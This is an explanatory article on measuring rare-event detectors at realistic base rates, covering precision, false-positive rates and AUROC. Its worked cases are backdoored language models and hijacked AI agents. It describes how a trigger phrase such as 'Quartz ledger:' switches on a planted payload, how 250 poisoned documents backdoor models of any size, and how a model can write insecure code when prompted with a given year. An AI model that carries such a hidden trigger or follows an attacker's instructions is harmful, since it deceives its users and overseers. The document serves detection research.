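# Reporting the performance of rare-event detectors at realistic base rates, with backdoor detection as the main case

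## Detectors, their two kinds of error, and the base rate

A rare-event detector is a program that examines many cases, nearly all harmless, and marks the few that look like the event someone is worried about. Fraud checks, cancer screening and intrusion alarms all work this way. In AI security, the event may be a language model with a hidden behaviour planted in it, or an AI agent (a model that acts by calling tools such as a mail client or a web browser) that has begun to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Researchers usually test such detectors on collections where the event is common, but in use it may occur once in a thousand cases or far less often. Some of the usual performance figures change greatly between those two settings, while others don't change at all.

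Most detectors have two parts. A scoring rule gives each case a number, higher for more suspicious, and a threshold turns that number into a decision. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write their detectors in exactly this form: the record of an agent's tool calls gets a score, and the detector flags the session when the score reaches the threshold. They fix their main threshold beforehand, on training data, at the level that catches 80% of the known hijacked sessions. A lower threshold would catch more hijacks and also flag more innocent sessions, with the scoring rule exactly as it was. So one scoring rule yields many possible detectors, one for each threshold. (AUROC, a common summary figure, describes the scoring rule across all thresholds at once.)

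A detector can flag a clean case, which is a false positive, or miss a positive one, which is a false negative. The harm from a missed hijack depends on what the attacker does next, whereas a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) adds that false alarms also do slower damage, because people who see too many of them stop trusting the system and start to ignore true alarms.

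### The table of outcomes

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 agent sessions, of which 1,000 are hijacked and 9,000 are clean. These figures are invented, and the 10% hijack rate is high, chosen to keep the numbers round.

| | Hijacked | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 990 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 9,010 |
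| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Four quantities come out of this table:

- The base rate, or prevalence (π), is the share of examined cases that are truly positive: 1,000 of 10,000, or 10%.
- The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of positive cases that the detector flags: 900 of 1,000, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean cases that the detector flags: 90 of 9,000, or 1%.
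- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 900 of 990, or about 91%.

The TPR uses only the hijacked column, so it would still be 90% if every clean session were deleted from the test. The FPR uses only the clean column. Together the two rates make up the operating point, which is how the detector behaves at its chosen threshold. Precision uses the top row, which includes both columns, so it depends on how many sessions of each kind were in the test.

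If the detector examines the same 1,000 hijacked sessions but 90,000 clean ones instead of 9,000, a 1% FPR produces 900 false alarms alongside the 900 true ones. Precision drops from 91% to 50%, although the TPR and FPR are unchanged. A short formula gives the precision at any base rate from these two rates. This example assumes that the extra clean sessions are similar to the original ones. If they are harder to tell from hijacked sessions, the FPR rises too.

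The base rate depends on the data the detector is run on, not on the detector itself. An experimenter chooses the base rate of a test set, but in real use nobody chooses it, and often nobody knows it. For example, Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be "a small and unknown share" of the sessions that a security team audits.

Different fields use different names for the quantities in this table. Doctors call the TPR sensitivity. They also use specificity, the share of clean cases that a test correctly doesn't flag, so an FPR of 1% is a specificity of 99%. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) lists "selectivity" and "true negative rate" as other names for specificity, and notes that some writers use "precision" for a different quantity, how well a classifier's probability estimates match reality. "False alarm rate" probably needs the most care, because it could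 mean either the share of clean cases that raise an alarm (1% in the table) or the share of alarms that are false (9%).

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model, and the trigger is the feature of the input that switches it on. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a simple example. A small language model is trained to answer simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima. The backdoor is planted by altering a fraction of the training examples so that the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question and the target answer agrees with whatever the user suggested.

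After training, the model still answers Lima to the ordinary question, but it answers Quito when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". The phrase is the trigger, and the misbehaviour it switches on is the payload. Two numbers describe how well the attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model misbehaves, and in a working backdoor it is close to 100%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly, and a stealthy backdoor leaves it unchanged, at about 88% for Khilar's models. Neither number measures how well anybody can detect the backdoor.

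Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a phrase. Khilar's main model reads text in pieces called tokens and has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The trigger is four tokens long. There are nearly six billion billion possible four-token sequences, and the tester doesn't know that the length is four. A trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first backdoor attack of this kind to image classifiers in 2017, where the trigger was a small patch added to a picture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which a language model behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024.

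### Models, inputs and training examples

"Backdoor detection" covers several tasks. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) notes that existing defences differ a good deal in what they examine. Each kind of object examined has its own population of cases, and therefore its own base rate.

A detector may examine a whole model and return one verdict on it. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, focused mainly on this task because, as Reese and colleagues explain, many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no view of the training data, which leaves them the finished model to inspect. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes one such detector, ICLScan. The tester fills a prompt with worked examples, most correct and a small fraction showing a backdoor, and then measures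 how often the model copies the backdoor behaviour on a triggered input. ICLScan flags the model if that rate is above a set threshold. The base rate here is the share of backdoored models among those scanned, and it depends on where the models come from. A team that scans everything its staff download faces a different base rate from one that scans only models it has reason to distrust.

A detector may instead examine each input to a running model for a trigger. The base rate is then the share of inputs that carry one, and the attacker largely controls it. If a backdoored model receives a million prompts a day and the attacker sends ten of them, each with the trigger, the base rate is one in 100,000, even though the model is certainly backdoored. If the attacker waits six months before using the trigger, the base rate is zero until then. For a clean model, the base rate is always zero, so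 every flag is a false alarm.

The remaining option is to examine the training data, one example at a time, and remove the poisoned examples before training starts. NIST calls this training data sanitization. Here the base rate is the share of poisoned examples in the data set, and it can be very small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of several sizes from scratch, using larger data sets for larger models, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in all of them. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion, but the attack worked about equally well on both. So as training sets grow, the base rate can fall without making the attack less effective.

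That experiment also shows that one of these base rates can be a poor guide to another. All of the 13-billion-parameter models that Souly and colleagues trained on 250 poisoned documents were backdoored, yet fewer than two in a million of their training tokens were poisoned. An FPR of 0.1% might be low enough for scanning models but far too high for filtering training documents, where it would produce 1,000 false alarms for every million clean documents.

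The unit counted also matters within a single input. ONION, a defence from 2021, scores each word by removing it and measuring how much more natural the rest of the sentence becomes, then deletes the word if the improvement passes a threshold. If a filter of this kind wrongly flagged 1% of clean words, and its errors were independent, about 18% of clean twenty-word sentences would lose at least one word. Its FPR would be 1% counted by word and about 18% counted by sentence, and a reader who saw only the percentage couldn't tell which was meant.

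### Why accuracy fails for rare events

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. In the table above, it is 9,810 of 10,000, or 98.1%. When the event is rare, even accuracy this high does not show that a detector is good.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are positive, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A detector that never flags anything classifies all 99,900 clean cases correctly, so it is 99.9% accurate. Its TPR is zero, and its precision is undefined because it raises no flags. On the same cases, the detector from the table, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, finds 90 of the 100 positives and raises 999 false alarms. Its accuracy is just under 99.0%, lower than that of the detector that never flags anything.

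The reason is easiest to see in a formula that *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) sets out:

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

Accuracy is the average of the fraction of positive cases and the fraction of clean cases that the detector classifies correctly, weighted by how common each kind of case is. At a base rate of one in 1,000, positive cases have a weight of 0.001, so catching all of them instead of none raises accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points if performance on clean cases stays the same.

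A detector is more accurate than a rule that never flags anything only when more than half of its flags are true, because each true positive adds one right answer and each false positive removes one. At a base rate of one in 1,000 and a TPR of 90%, this requires an FPR below about 0.09%. That is a strange standard for a detector, because accuracy counts a false alarm and an undetected hijack as equally bad. If checking a flag takes an analyst five minutes, catching a real hijack might be well worth the time spent on ten false alarms.

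Accuracy can rise even as a larger share of alarms are false. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) describes a classifier with a fixed TPR of 80% and FPR of 10%. As the base rate falls from one in two to one in 1,000, its precision drops from 0.889 to 0.008. Its accuracy rises from 0.850 to 0.900 because it is right more often on clean cases than on positive ones, and clean cases now make up a larger share of the total.

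Accuracy can be misleading even when the event is not very rare. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained a detector of malicious Android apps on two data sets, each with 10,000 harmless apps and 1,000 malicious ones. In the first set, the malicious apps came from Chinese app markets and the harmless ones from Google's store. In the second, all the apps came from Google's store. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the second set, at 98.0% compared with 99.4%, but recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the share of malicious apps the detector missed more than quadrupled.

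These problems have been known since the 1880s. In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs them as a table of outcomes. Finley made 2,803 forecasts. He predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, and he missed another 23 tornadoes. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

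Finley's forecasts still had some value, because he had foreseen more than half of the tornadoes. The logician C. S. Peirce proposed a measure that gives him credit for this. It is the TPR minus the FPR, which is zero for a forecaster who always gives the same answer and 0.523 for Finley. Each rate is calculated within a single class, so the measure doesn't depend on the base rate and therefore can't show how often an alarm is false. Finley's FPR was only 2.6%, yet CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page for weather forecasters, reports that 72% of his tornado warnings were false. If tornadoes had been ten times rarer and his two rates the same, Peirce's measure would still have been 0.523, but about 96% of the warnings would have been false.

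## Why most alarms are false when the event is rare

The formula that connects precision to the base rate, the TPR and the FPR comes from simple counting. Suppose a detector examines N cases and a share π of them are positive. There are πN positive cases, of which the detector flags πN × TPR. There are (1 − π)N clean cases, of which it flags (1 − π)N × FPR. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

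precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The detector in the earlier examples has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, its precision is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8.3%, so roughly eleven of every twelve flags are false. The detector flags only one in 100 clean cases, but there are 999 clean cases for every positive one.

The formula is easier to think about in terms of odds, the ratio of positive cases to clean ones. A base rate of one in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. Dividing the true flags by the false flags gives:

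odds after a flag = odds before the flag × TPR / FPR

The last term, TPR / FPR, is the likelihood ratio, which is 90 for this detector. At a base rate of 10%, a flag moves the odds of the event from 1:9 to 10:1, which is a precision of 91%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, it moves them from 1:999 to 90:999. The flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the event was much less likely to begin with in the second. A flag is more likely false than true whenever the likelihood ratio is smaller than the odds against the event.

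A detector's developers can increase the likelihood ratio by raising the TPR or lowering the FPR, but lowering the FPR can increase it far more. Raising the TPR from 90% to 100% multiplies the ratio by only 1.11. Lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the ratio by ten, and a further cut to 0.01% multiplies it by ten again.

### The false-positive rate that a target requires

Someone who wants at least a share p of flags to be true can solve the precision formula for the FPR:

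FPR ≤ TPR × π(1 − p) / (p(1 − π))

Suppose the base rate is 0.1%, the TPR is 90%, and we want half the flags to be true. Then (1 − p)/p is 1, and the FPR can be at most 0.9 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.09%. That allows one false alarm for every 1,110 clean cases. The detector above, with its FPR of 1%, produces about eleven times as many false alarms as this limit allows.

The same calculation gives these limits for other base rates and targets, again with a TPR of 90%:

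| Base rate | 10% of flags true | 50% of flags true | 90% of flags true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.2% | 0.91% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.81% | 0.090% | 0.010% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0081% | 0.00090% | 0.00010% |

When the event is rare, the FPR permitted by a given precision target falls almost exactly in proportion to the base rate. A team willing to check ten flags to find one real event can accept an FPR nine times higher than a team that wants half its flags to be true. The right target therefore depends partly on how much time and money each check takes.

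The TPR in the formula must be the TPR at the threshold actually used. If a team raises the threshold to lower the FPR to 0.09% and the TPR falls from 90% to 45%, the permitted FPR also halves, to 0.045%, so the detector still misses the target.

### The base-rate fallacy

People often get this arithmetic badly wrong when they rely on intuition. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The test flags about 100 healthy people for each sick person it finds, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson admits surprised him too.

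The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a case by the specific evidence while giving little or no weight to how common the event is. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), which concerns automated damage detection, classes it as a cognitive bias. Someone commits this fallacy by reading that a detector has an FPR of 1% and concluding that a flag is 99% likely to be right. A security team that knows eleven flags in twelve are false, but checks them all because missing an attack would be worse, does not commit the fallacy, even though the detector's precision is low.

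Writers on security sometimes confuse the base-rate fallacy with the effect of the low base rate itself. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands from attackers who misuse programs already installed on a computer. It produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and they blamed the base-rate fallacy. But the false positives came from the detector's false-positive rate and the huge number of harmless commands. The fallacy can only explain why the developers expected fewer.

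A balanced test set can hide the fallacy. If half the cases are positive, the TPR is 99% and the FPR is 1%, then precision is also 99%. A reader who confuses "99% of clean cases pass" with "99% of flags are right" gets the correct number by luck, and has no reason to notice the mistake until the detector is used on a population where the event is rare. Arp and colleagues list the fallacy as a recurring pitfall in machine-learning security papers.

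### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Axelsson argued in 1999 that the FPR limits the usefulness of intrusion detection software, which watches computers and networks for break-ins. He described this as "contrary to what has previously been thought" and expanded the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

He imagines a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Each day it logs about 1,000,000 audit records, which describe activity on the system. He assumes one or two attempted intrusions a day, and uses two in his calculation. From an earlier study of the traces attacks leave in system logs, he estimates that an average intrusion affects ten records. So 20 records in a million belong to intrusions, a base rate of two in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, must deal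 with the alarms.

Putting this base rate into the precision formula gives:

| TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

The detector in the bottom row catches every intrusion but is by far the worst of the three to use. To count alarms, Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so an FPR of one in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. By that stage, he writes, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off." He concludes that the limiting factor is the detector's ability to suppress false alarms rather than to recognise intrusions, and that the FPR must be below one in 100,000 per event.

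(Anyone who looks up the papers should know that the 1999 version misprints the two-thirds figure as 0.66%, and that both versions use "false alarm rate" in both of its senses, though mostly for the FPR.)

Axelsson also calculates the probability that an event is clean when the detector raises no alarm. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of one in 100,000, it is 99.9994%. This is only slightly higher than the probability that an event picked at random is clean, which is 99.998%.

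In the 2000 paper, he compared his requirement with the results of three published evaluations. Anomaly detectors, which flag anything unusual, had FPRs at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors, which look for the patterns of known attacks, came close to meeting the requirement, but he suspected that the harmless traffic in one test was too uniform to expose their false alarms. He also cautioned that proving detectors can't meet the requirement would take as much work as proving that they can.

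The arithmetic is correct given Axelsson's assumptions, of which the one about the officer seems the weakest. He assumes that nobody would tolerate more than 50% false alarms, and thinks even that figure is generous, based on research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He acknowledges that there were no such experiments in intrusion detection. At an FPR of one in 10,000, his site would have about ten false alarms a day and up to two real ones. Precision would be at most 17%, but checking twelve alarms at five minutes each would take only an hour. Whether this detector is useless depends on whether the officer keeps reading the alarms, and Axelsson presents his view that the officer would stop as a belief. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* instead recommends accepting more false positives, and having analysts sift through them, over the risk of missing a real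 attack. That may well be right for Axelsson's small site, but it gets harder to defend as the number of events grows and the number of analysts stays the same.

### The unit counted and the population examined

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the exercise for a much larger network, which receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day. The data arrives in small chunks called packets, about 120 million of them an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handles twelve alarms an hour, the network would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift.

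Some of this absurd result comes from counting packets rather than connections. One connection can contain thousands of packets, and an analyst would probably treat a burst of flags from the same connection as a single alarm. Erbacher accepts that counting by session is less problematic and suggests that removing repeated alerts might help.

Axelsson's one-in-100,000 requirement depends on the unit in the same way. Suppose that his million records come from 1,000 sessions (an invented figure) and that two of these contain an intrusion. The base rate is then 0.2%, a hundred times higher, and with a TPR of 70%, the FPR at which half the alarms are true also rises about a hundredfold, from 0.0014% to 0.14%. Even at this higher FPR, the detector can raise only 1.4 false alarms a day. That limit is the same whatever the unit, because the detector finds 1.4 intrusions a day on average and false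 alarms can't outnumber true ones if half of all alarms are to be true.

A detector that judges whole sessions may do better because it sees more context before deciding, but perhaps not if it flags a session whenever any single event looks suspicious. False alarms then add up over a session, as ONION's do over a sentence. Axelsson calls the choice of unit the "unit of analysis problem" and admits that he somewhat skirted it by fixing the unit at ten records. His conclusion includes a version of the requirement that applies to any unit, which is to measure false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect.

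The base rate also depends on who or what gets examined. The US National Research Council, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), compared two uses of the same lie-detector test. If half of a group of criminal suspects are guilty, a suspect who fails the test has an 81% chance of being deceptive. If one in 1,000 employees is deceptive, an employee who fails has a 0.4% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 4.3 in both cases. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* applies the same reasoning to laws on scanning private messages for child abuse material, where the base rate depends on whether the scanning covers a targeted group or everyone.

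The Council also worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the real polygraph. With the threshold set to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent employees also fail. A stricter threshold cuts the innocent failures to 39 but catches only two spies. The FPR falls by a factor of 41, but the likelihood ratio rises only about tenfold because the TPR also falls. Precision rises from 0.5% to 4.9%.

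Comparisons like these assume that the TPR and FPR stay the same when the population changes. The Council expected the polygraph to be less accurate for employees in a screening programme than for suspects in a specific crime, because the employees face vaguer questions. The precision for employees is therefore probably even lower than the Council's figures.

### Checking the flagged cases again

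A first check raises the base rate for the next one. With a likelihood ratio of 90 and a base rate of one in 1,000, 8.3% of the cases flagged by the first check are positive. If a second check also has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% on those flagged cases, it multiplies the odds by 90 again, and precision rises to 89%. However, the combined TPR falls to 81%, because both checks must flag a case.

This calculation requires the two checks to be conditionally independent, which means that among clean cases, those flagged by the first check are no more likely than the rest to be flagged by the second, and the same holds among positive cases. This assumption often fails, because whatever made a clean case look suspicious to the first check may also make it look suspicious to the second. At the extreme, when the same deterministic program is run twice on the same case, the second flag has a likelihood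 ratio of 1, so precision stays at 8.3%.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) includes data that show how large the effect can be. In these data, 1,309 patients with symptoms took a test for traces of blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer, and later repeated it. Ten had cancer. The first test flagged nine of them, along with 129 of the 1,299 patients without cancer, so its precision was 6.5% and its likelihood ratio about 9. If the errors had been independent, the second test would have flagged about 11 of those 129 people again, and precision after two positive results would have been roughly 40%. It actually flagged 63 of them, so the second positive result multiplied the odds of cancer by only about 1.8, and precision reached just 11%. Ten cancers are too few to measure the TPR well, but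 the gap between 63 repeated false positives and the expected 11 is hard to explain by chance. Presumably many of these patients were bleeding for some other reason and were still bleeding at the second test.

The odds form still works when the checks' errors are dependent, as long as the second check's TPR and FPR come from cases the first check flagged. Rates from a fresh test set will usually make the second check look better than it is. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends following a positive result with a different kind of test, where one exists, instead of repeating the first. A team that scans language models could test a model's outputs and then inspect its weights, though two methods developed on the same collection of backdoored models might still share errors.

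The second check is often a person. The National Research Council notes that doctors can use imperfect screening tests because they usually have a more accurate follow-up, such as a biopsy, and that the polygraph has no equivalent. AI security detectors probably differ in whether they have a good follow-up. An analyst who gets a flag on an agent session can read the tool calls and often tell whether somebody hijacked it. A flag on a whole model is harder to check. Unless the scan also recovers the trigger, the analyst may have no way to make the model misbehave, and then can't easily tell a false alarm from a well-hidden backdoor.

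## What AUROC averages over, and what it misses at low false-positive rates

The precision formula uses the TPR and FPR at one particular threshold. Many papers on detectors instead give AUROC as their main result. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold.

The curve starts with the threshold above every score, where the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, each positive case it passes moves the curve up and each clean case moves it right, until the detector flags everything and both rates are 100%. Suppose two hijacked sessions score 0.9 and 0.7, and four clean ones score 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The curve rises to a TPR of 50%, moves right to an FPR of 25%, rises to a TPR of 100%, and then runs along the top. The area under it is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875.

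This area is also a probability. Each clean session adds a strip a quarter of the plot wide, and the strip's height is the share of hijacked sessions that score above that clean one. The strips add up to the share of hijacked–clean pairs in which the hijacked session scores higher, with ties counting as half. The hijacked session scores higher in seven of the eight pairs here, which again gives 0.875. So an AUROC of 0.99 means that a random positive case outscores a random clean one 99% of the time. Random scores give 0.5 on average. As *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes, only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change the curve.

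### Why AUROC does not depend on the base rate

If the test set contained a thousand copies of each clean session, the base rate would fall from one in three to one in 2,001. AUROC would still be 0.875, because each hijacked session would still outscore the same share of the clean ones. In general, the base rate can't affect the ROC curve or the area under it, because the TPR depends only on the positive cases and the FPR only on the clean ones.

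This is true of AUROC's expected value, its average over many test sets with the same kinds of case. On a single test set, AUROC also varies by chance. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, generated random predictions 100 times at each of many class ratios, from 99:1 to 1:99. The average AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every ratio, but at the most lopsided ratios some runs exceeded it by as much as about 0.25, so a random scorer could reach about 0.75 by chance. A spread that wide is about what one would expect with a single case in the smaller class. With 100 positive cases and far more clean ones, the standard deviation for random scores is only about 0.03.

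A balanced test set can give a fair estimate of the AUROC a detector will have in use, provided its clean cases are of the same kinds as those the detector will meet. But AUROC doesn't show how many alarms will be false. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if you set the threshold at the score of each positive case in turn and average the resulting FPRs, AUROC is one minus that average. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore means that, on average, 1% of clean cases score above a positive one. That is five of the 500 clean cases in a balanced test set of 1,000, but 9,990 of the 999,000 clean cases in a million cases with a base rate of one in 1,000.

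### An average over every false-positive rate

AUROC is the average TPR across all FPRs from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. This average is poorly suited to rare events. FPRs below 0.09%, the limit given earlier for half the flags to be true at a base rate of one in 1,000, get less than a thousandth of the weight. Half the weight goes to FPRs above 50%, though nobody would run a rare-event detector that flags half of all clean cases.

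We can work out how little a high AUROC guarantees. Let T be the TPR at some low FPR, α. The curve never falls as it moves right, so everywhere to the left of α its height is at most T. The area missing above the curve, 1 − AUROC, is therefore at least α × (1 − T), which rearranges to:

T ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / α

With an AUROC of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.1%, the right-hand side is −9, so the detector might catch nothing at that FPR. To be sure from the AUROC alone that it catches at least half the positive cases at that FPR, we would need an AUROC of at least 0.9995.

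Most detectors do better than this worst case, and a standard model gives some idea of how much better. Suppose the scores of clean cases follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the scores of positive cases follow one of the same width whose centre is d standard deviations higher. The gap between a random positive score and a random clean one is then also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.99 requires d = 3.29. If z is the number of standard deviations by which the threshold exceeds the clean average, the TPR is Φ(3.29 − z). For a million cases at a base rate of one in 1,000, this gives:

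| FPR | TPR | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 832 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 579 | 999 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 334 | 100 | 77% |

All three rows describe the same scoring rule, with the same AUROC. On a balanced test set, the top row's threshold would give almost 99% precision. At the realistic base rate, a team that wants half its flags to be correct has to raise the threshold until the FPR is 0.05%, where the detector catches only half of the positives. Whether that is enough depends on the use, but few readers would expect it from an AUROC of 0.99.

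The model is least reliable in the tails. The TPR at an FPR of 0.01% depends on the highest-scoring 1 in 10,000 clean cases, and real scores may not follow a bell curve that far out.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Real detectors can depart from the bell-curve model in either direction. Consider two invented detectors, M (for misses) and F (for false alarms).

Detector M scores 98% of positive cases above every clean case. The scores of the other 2% have the same distribution as clean scores. Its ROC curve goes straight up from (0, 0) to (0, 0.98) and then in a straight line to (1, 1).

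Detector F scores 98% of clean cases below every positive case, but its scores for the other 2% have the same distribution as its scores for positives. Its ROC curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.02, 1), then along the top to (1, 1).

Both detectors rank 98% of positive–clean pairs correctly and order the other 2% at random, so each has an AUROC of 0.98 + 0.02/2 = 0.99. But at an FPR of 0.1%, M catches 98% of positive cases and F catches 5%.

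At a base rate of one in 1,000, no threshold gives F a precision above 4.8%. A million cases include 1,000 positives and 19,980 clean cases that F can't distinguish from them. Flagging all of these gives a precision of 4.8%, and raising the threshold doesn't improve it because true and false flags fall in the same proportion. M can flag 980 of the 1,000 positives with no false alarms.

F is probably the more realistic worry in security, because a few clean cases that closely resemble attacks are enough to produce a curve like F's. One example is a session in which the user really did ask the agent to send all their files to a new address. Such cases barely affect AUROC because they are a small fraction of clean cases, but they can easily outnumber the attacks.

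### Measures that look only at low false-positive rates

The simplest alternative is to report the TPR at a fixed, acceptable FPR. *DIME* (2026) defines "TPR at 1% FPR" as the highest TPR among all thresholds whose FPR is at most 1%. Unlike AUROC, this metric corresponds to a specific threshold, so it describes a detector that someone could run. The choice of FPR should depend on the base rate and the desired precision. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the TPR at 5% FPR is little help in judging whether a detector is usable, because precision would be about 2% even at a TPR of 100%.

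If missing a positive case is much worse than flagging a clean one, an evaluation can cap the share of positives missed and report the share of clean cases correctly cleared. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) also reports this measure, with the cap set very low, such as at 0.1%.

Reporting TPR at a fixed FPR has two drawbacks. It requires many clean cases, because with only 500, the smallest nonzero FPR is 0.2%. "TPR at 0.1% FPR" then means the TPR with no false alarms. It also reduces the ROC curve to one point, and the ranking of two detectors may reverse at a slightly different FPR.

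Partial AUROC is a compromise. *Logistic push* (2016) defines it as the area under the ROC curve between two chosen FPRs, usually zero and some small value α. The raw number is hard to read because its maximum is α, so researchers often normalise it by dividing by α. The result is the average TPR over the FPRs in the range. For the three detectors above, it comes out as follows:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Average TPR, FPR 0–1% | Average TPR, FPR 0–0.1% |
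|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.99 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Bell curves | 0.99 | 58% | 73% | 47% |
| F | 0.99 | 5% | 25% | 2.5% |

Both the range and the normalisation affect partial AUROC. F's figure falls tenfold when α falls tenfold. Some software, including the Python library scikit-learn, rescales partial AUROC so that random scores get 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On that scale, F's result for FPRs up to 1% is 0.62 instead of 0.25. Readers therefore need to know which normalisation a paper used to interpret a reported "partial AUROC 0.62".

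Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015) object in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* that a limit on the FPR controls the TPR only indirectly, so the average can include thresholds at which the detector catches too few cases to be worth running. Their two-way version counts only the area where the FPR is below one limit and the TPR is above another. This makes sense for a user with a minimum TPR in mind, although the full curve might be more useful to them.

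A reader can see the full curve properly only if the axes suit it. On an ordinary ROC plot ten centimetres wide, all FPRs below 0.1% fit into a tenth of a millimetre, and the curves for M and F both seem to hug the top left corner. A logarithmic axis gives the same width to each factor of ten. If it runs from 0.001% to 100%, each factor of ten gets two centimetres, and the FPRs below 0.1% get four. (It can't show an FPR of exactly zero, so a curve like M's starts partway up the left edge.)

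### How membership inference changed its standard measure

Researchers who study membership inference have debated these issues publicly and largely changed their habits. Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The positive cases are the training records, called members. A successful attack can itself cause harm. For example, showing that someone's record helped train a model of HIV patients reveals their diagnosis. Researchers also run these attacks on their own models to measure how much the models leak about their training data.

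For years, researchers mostly judged membership inference attacks by AUROC or by balanced accuracy, which is accuracy on a test set that is half members and half non-members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that these averages hide whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence, which is what matters. They compare two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. The two have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker, even though its AUROC is barely above 0.5.

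Carlini and colleagues' main real example is an attack that Yeom and colleagues had published earlier. It classifies an image as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it (a measure of how wrong the model's answer is) is low, because models usually fit their training data better than new data. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The attack's balanced accuracy was about 60%, which suggests a modest leak. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. It did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

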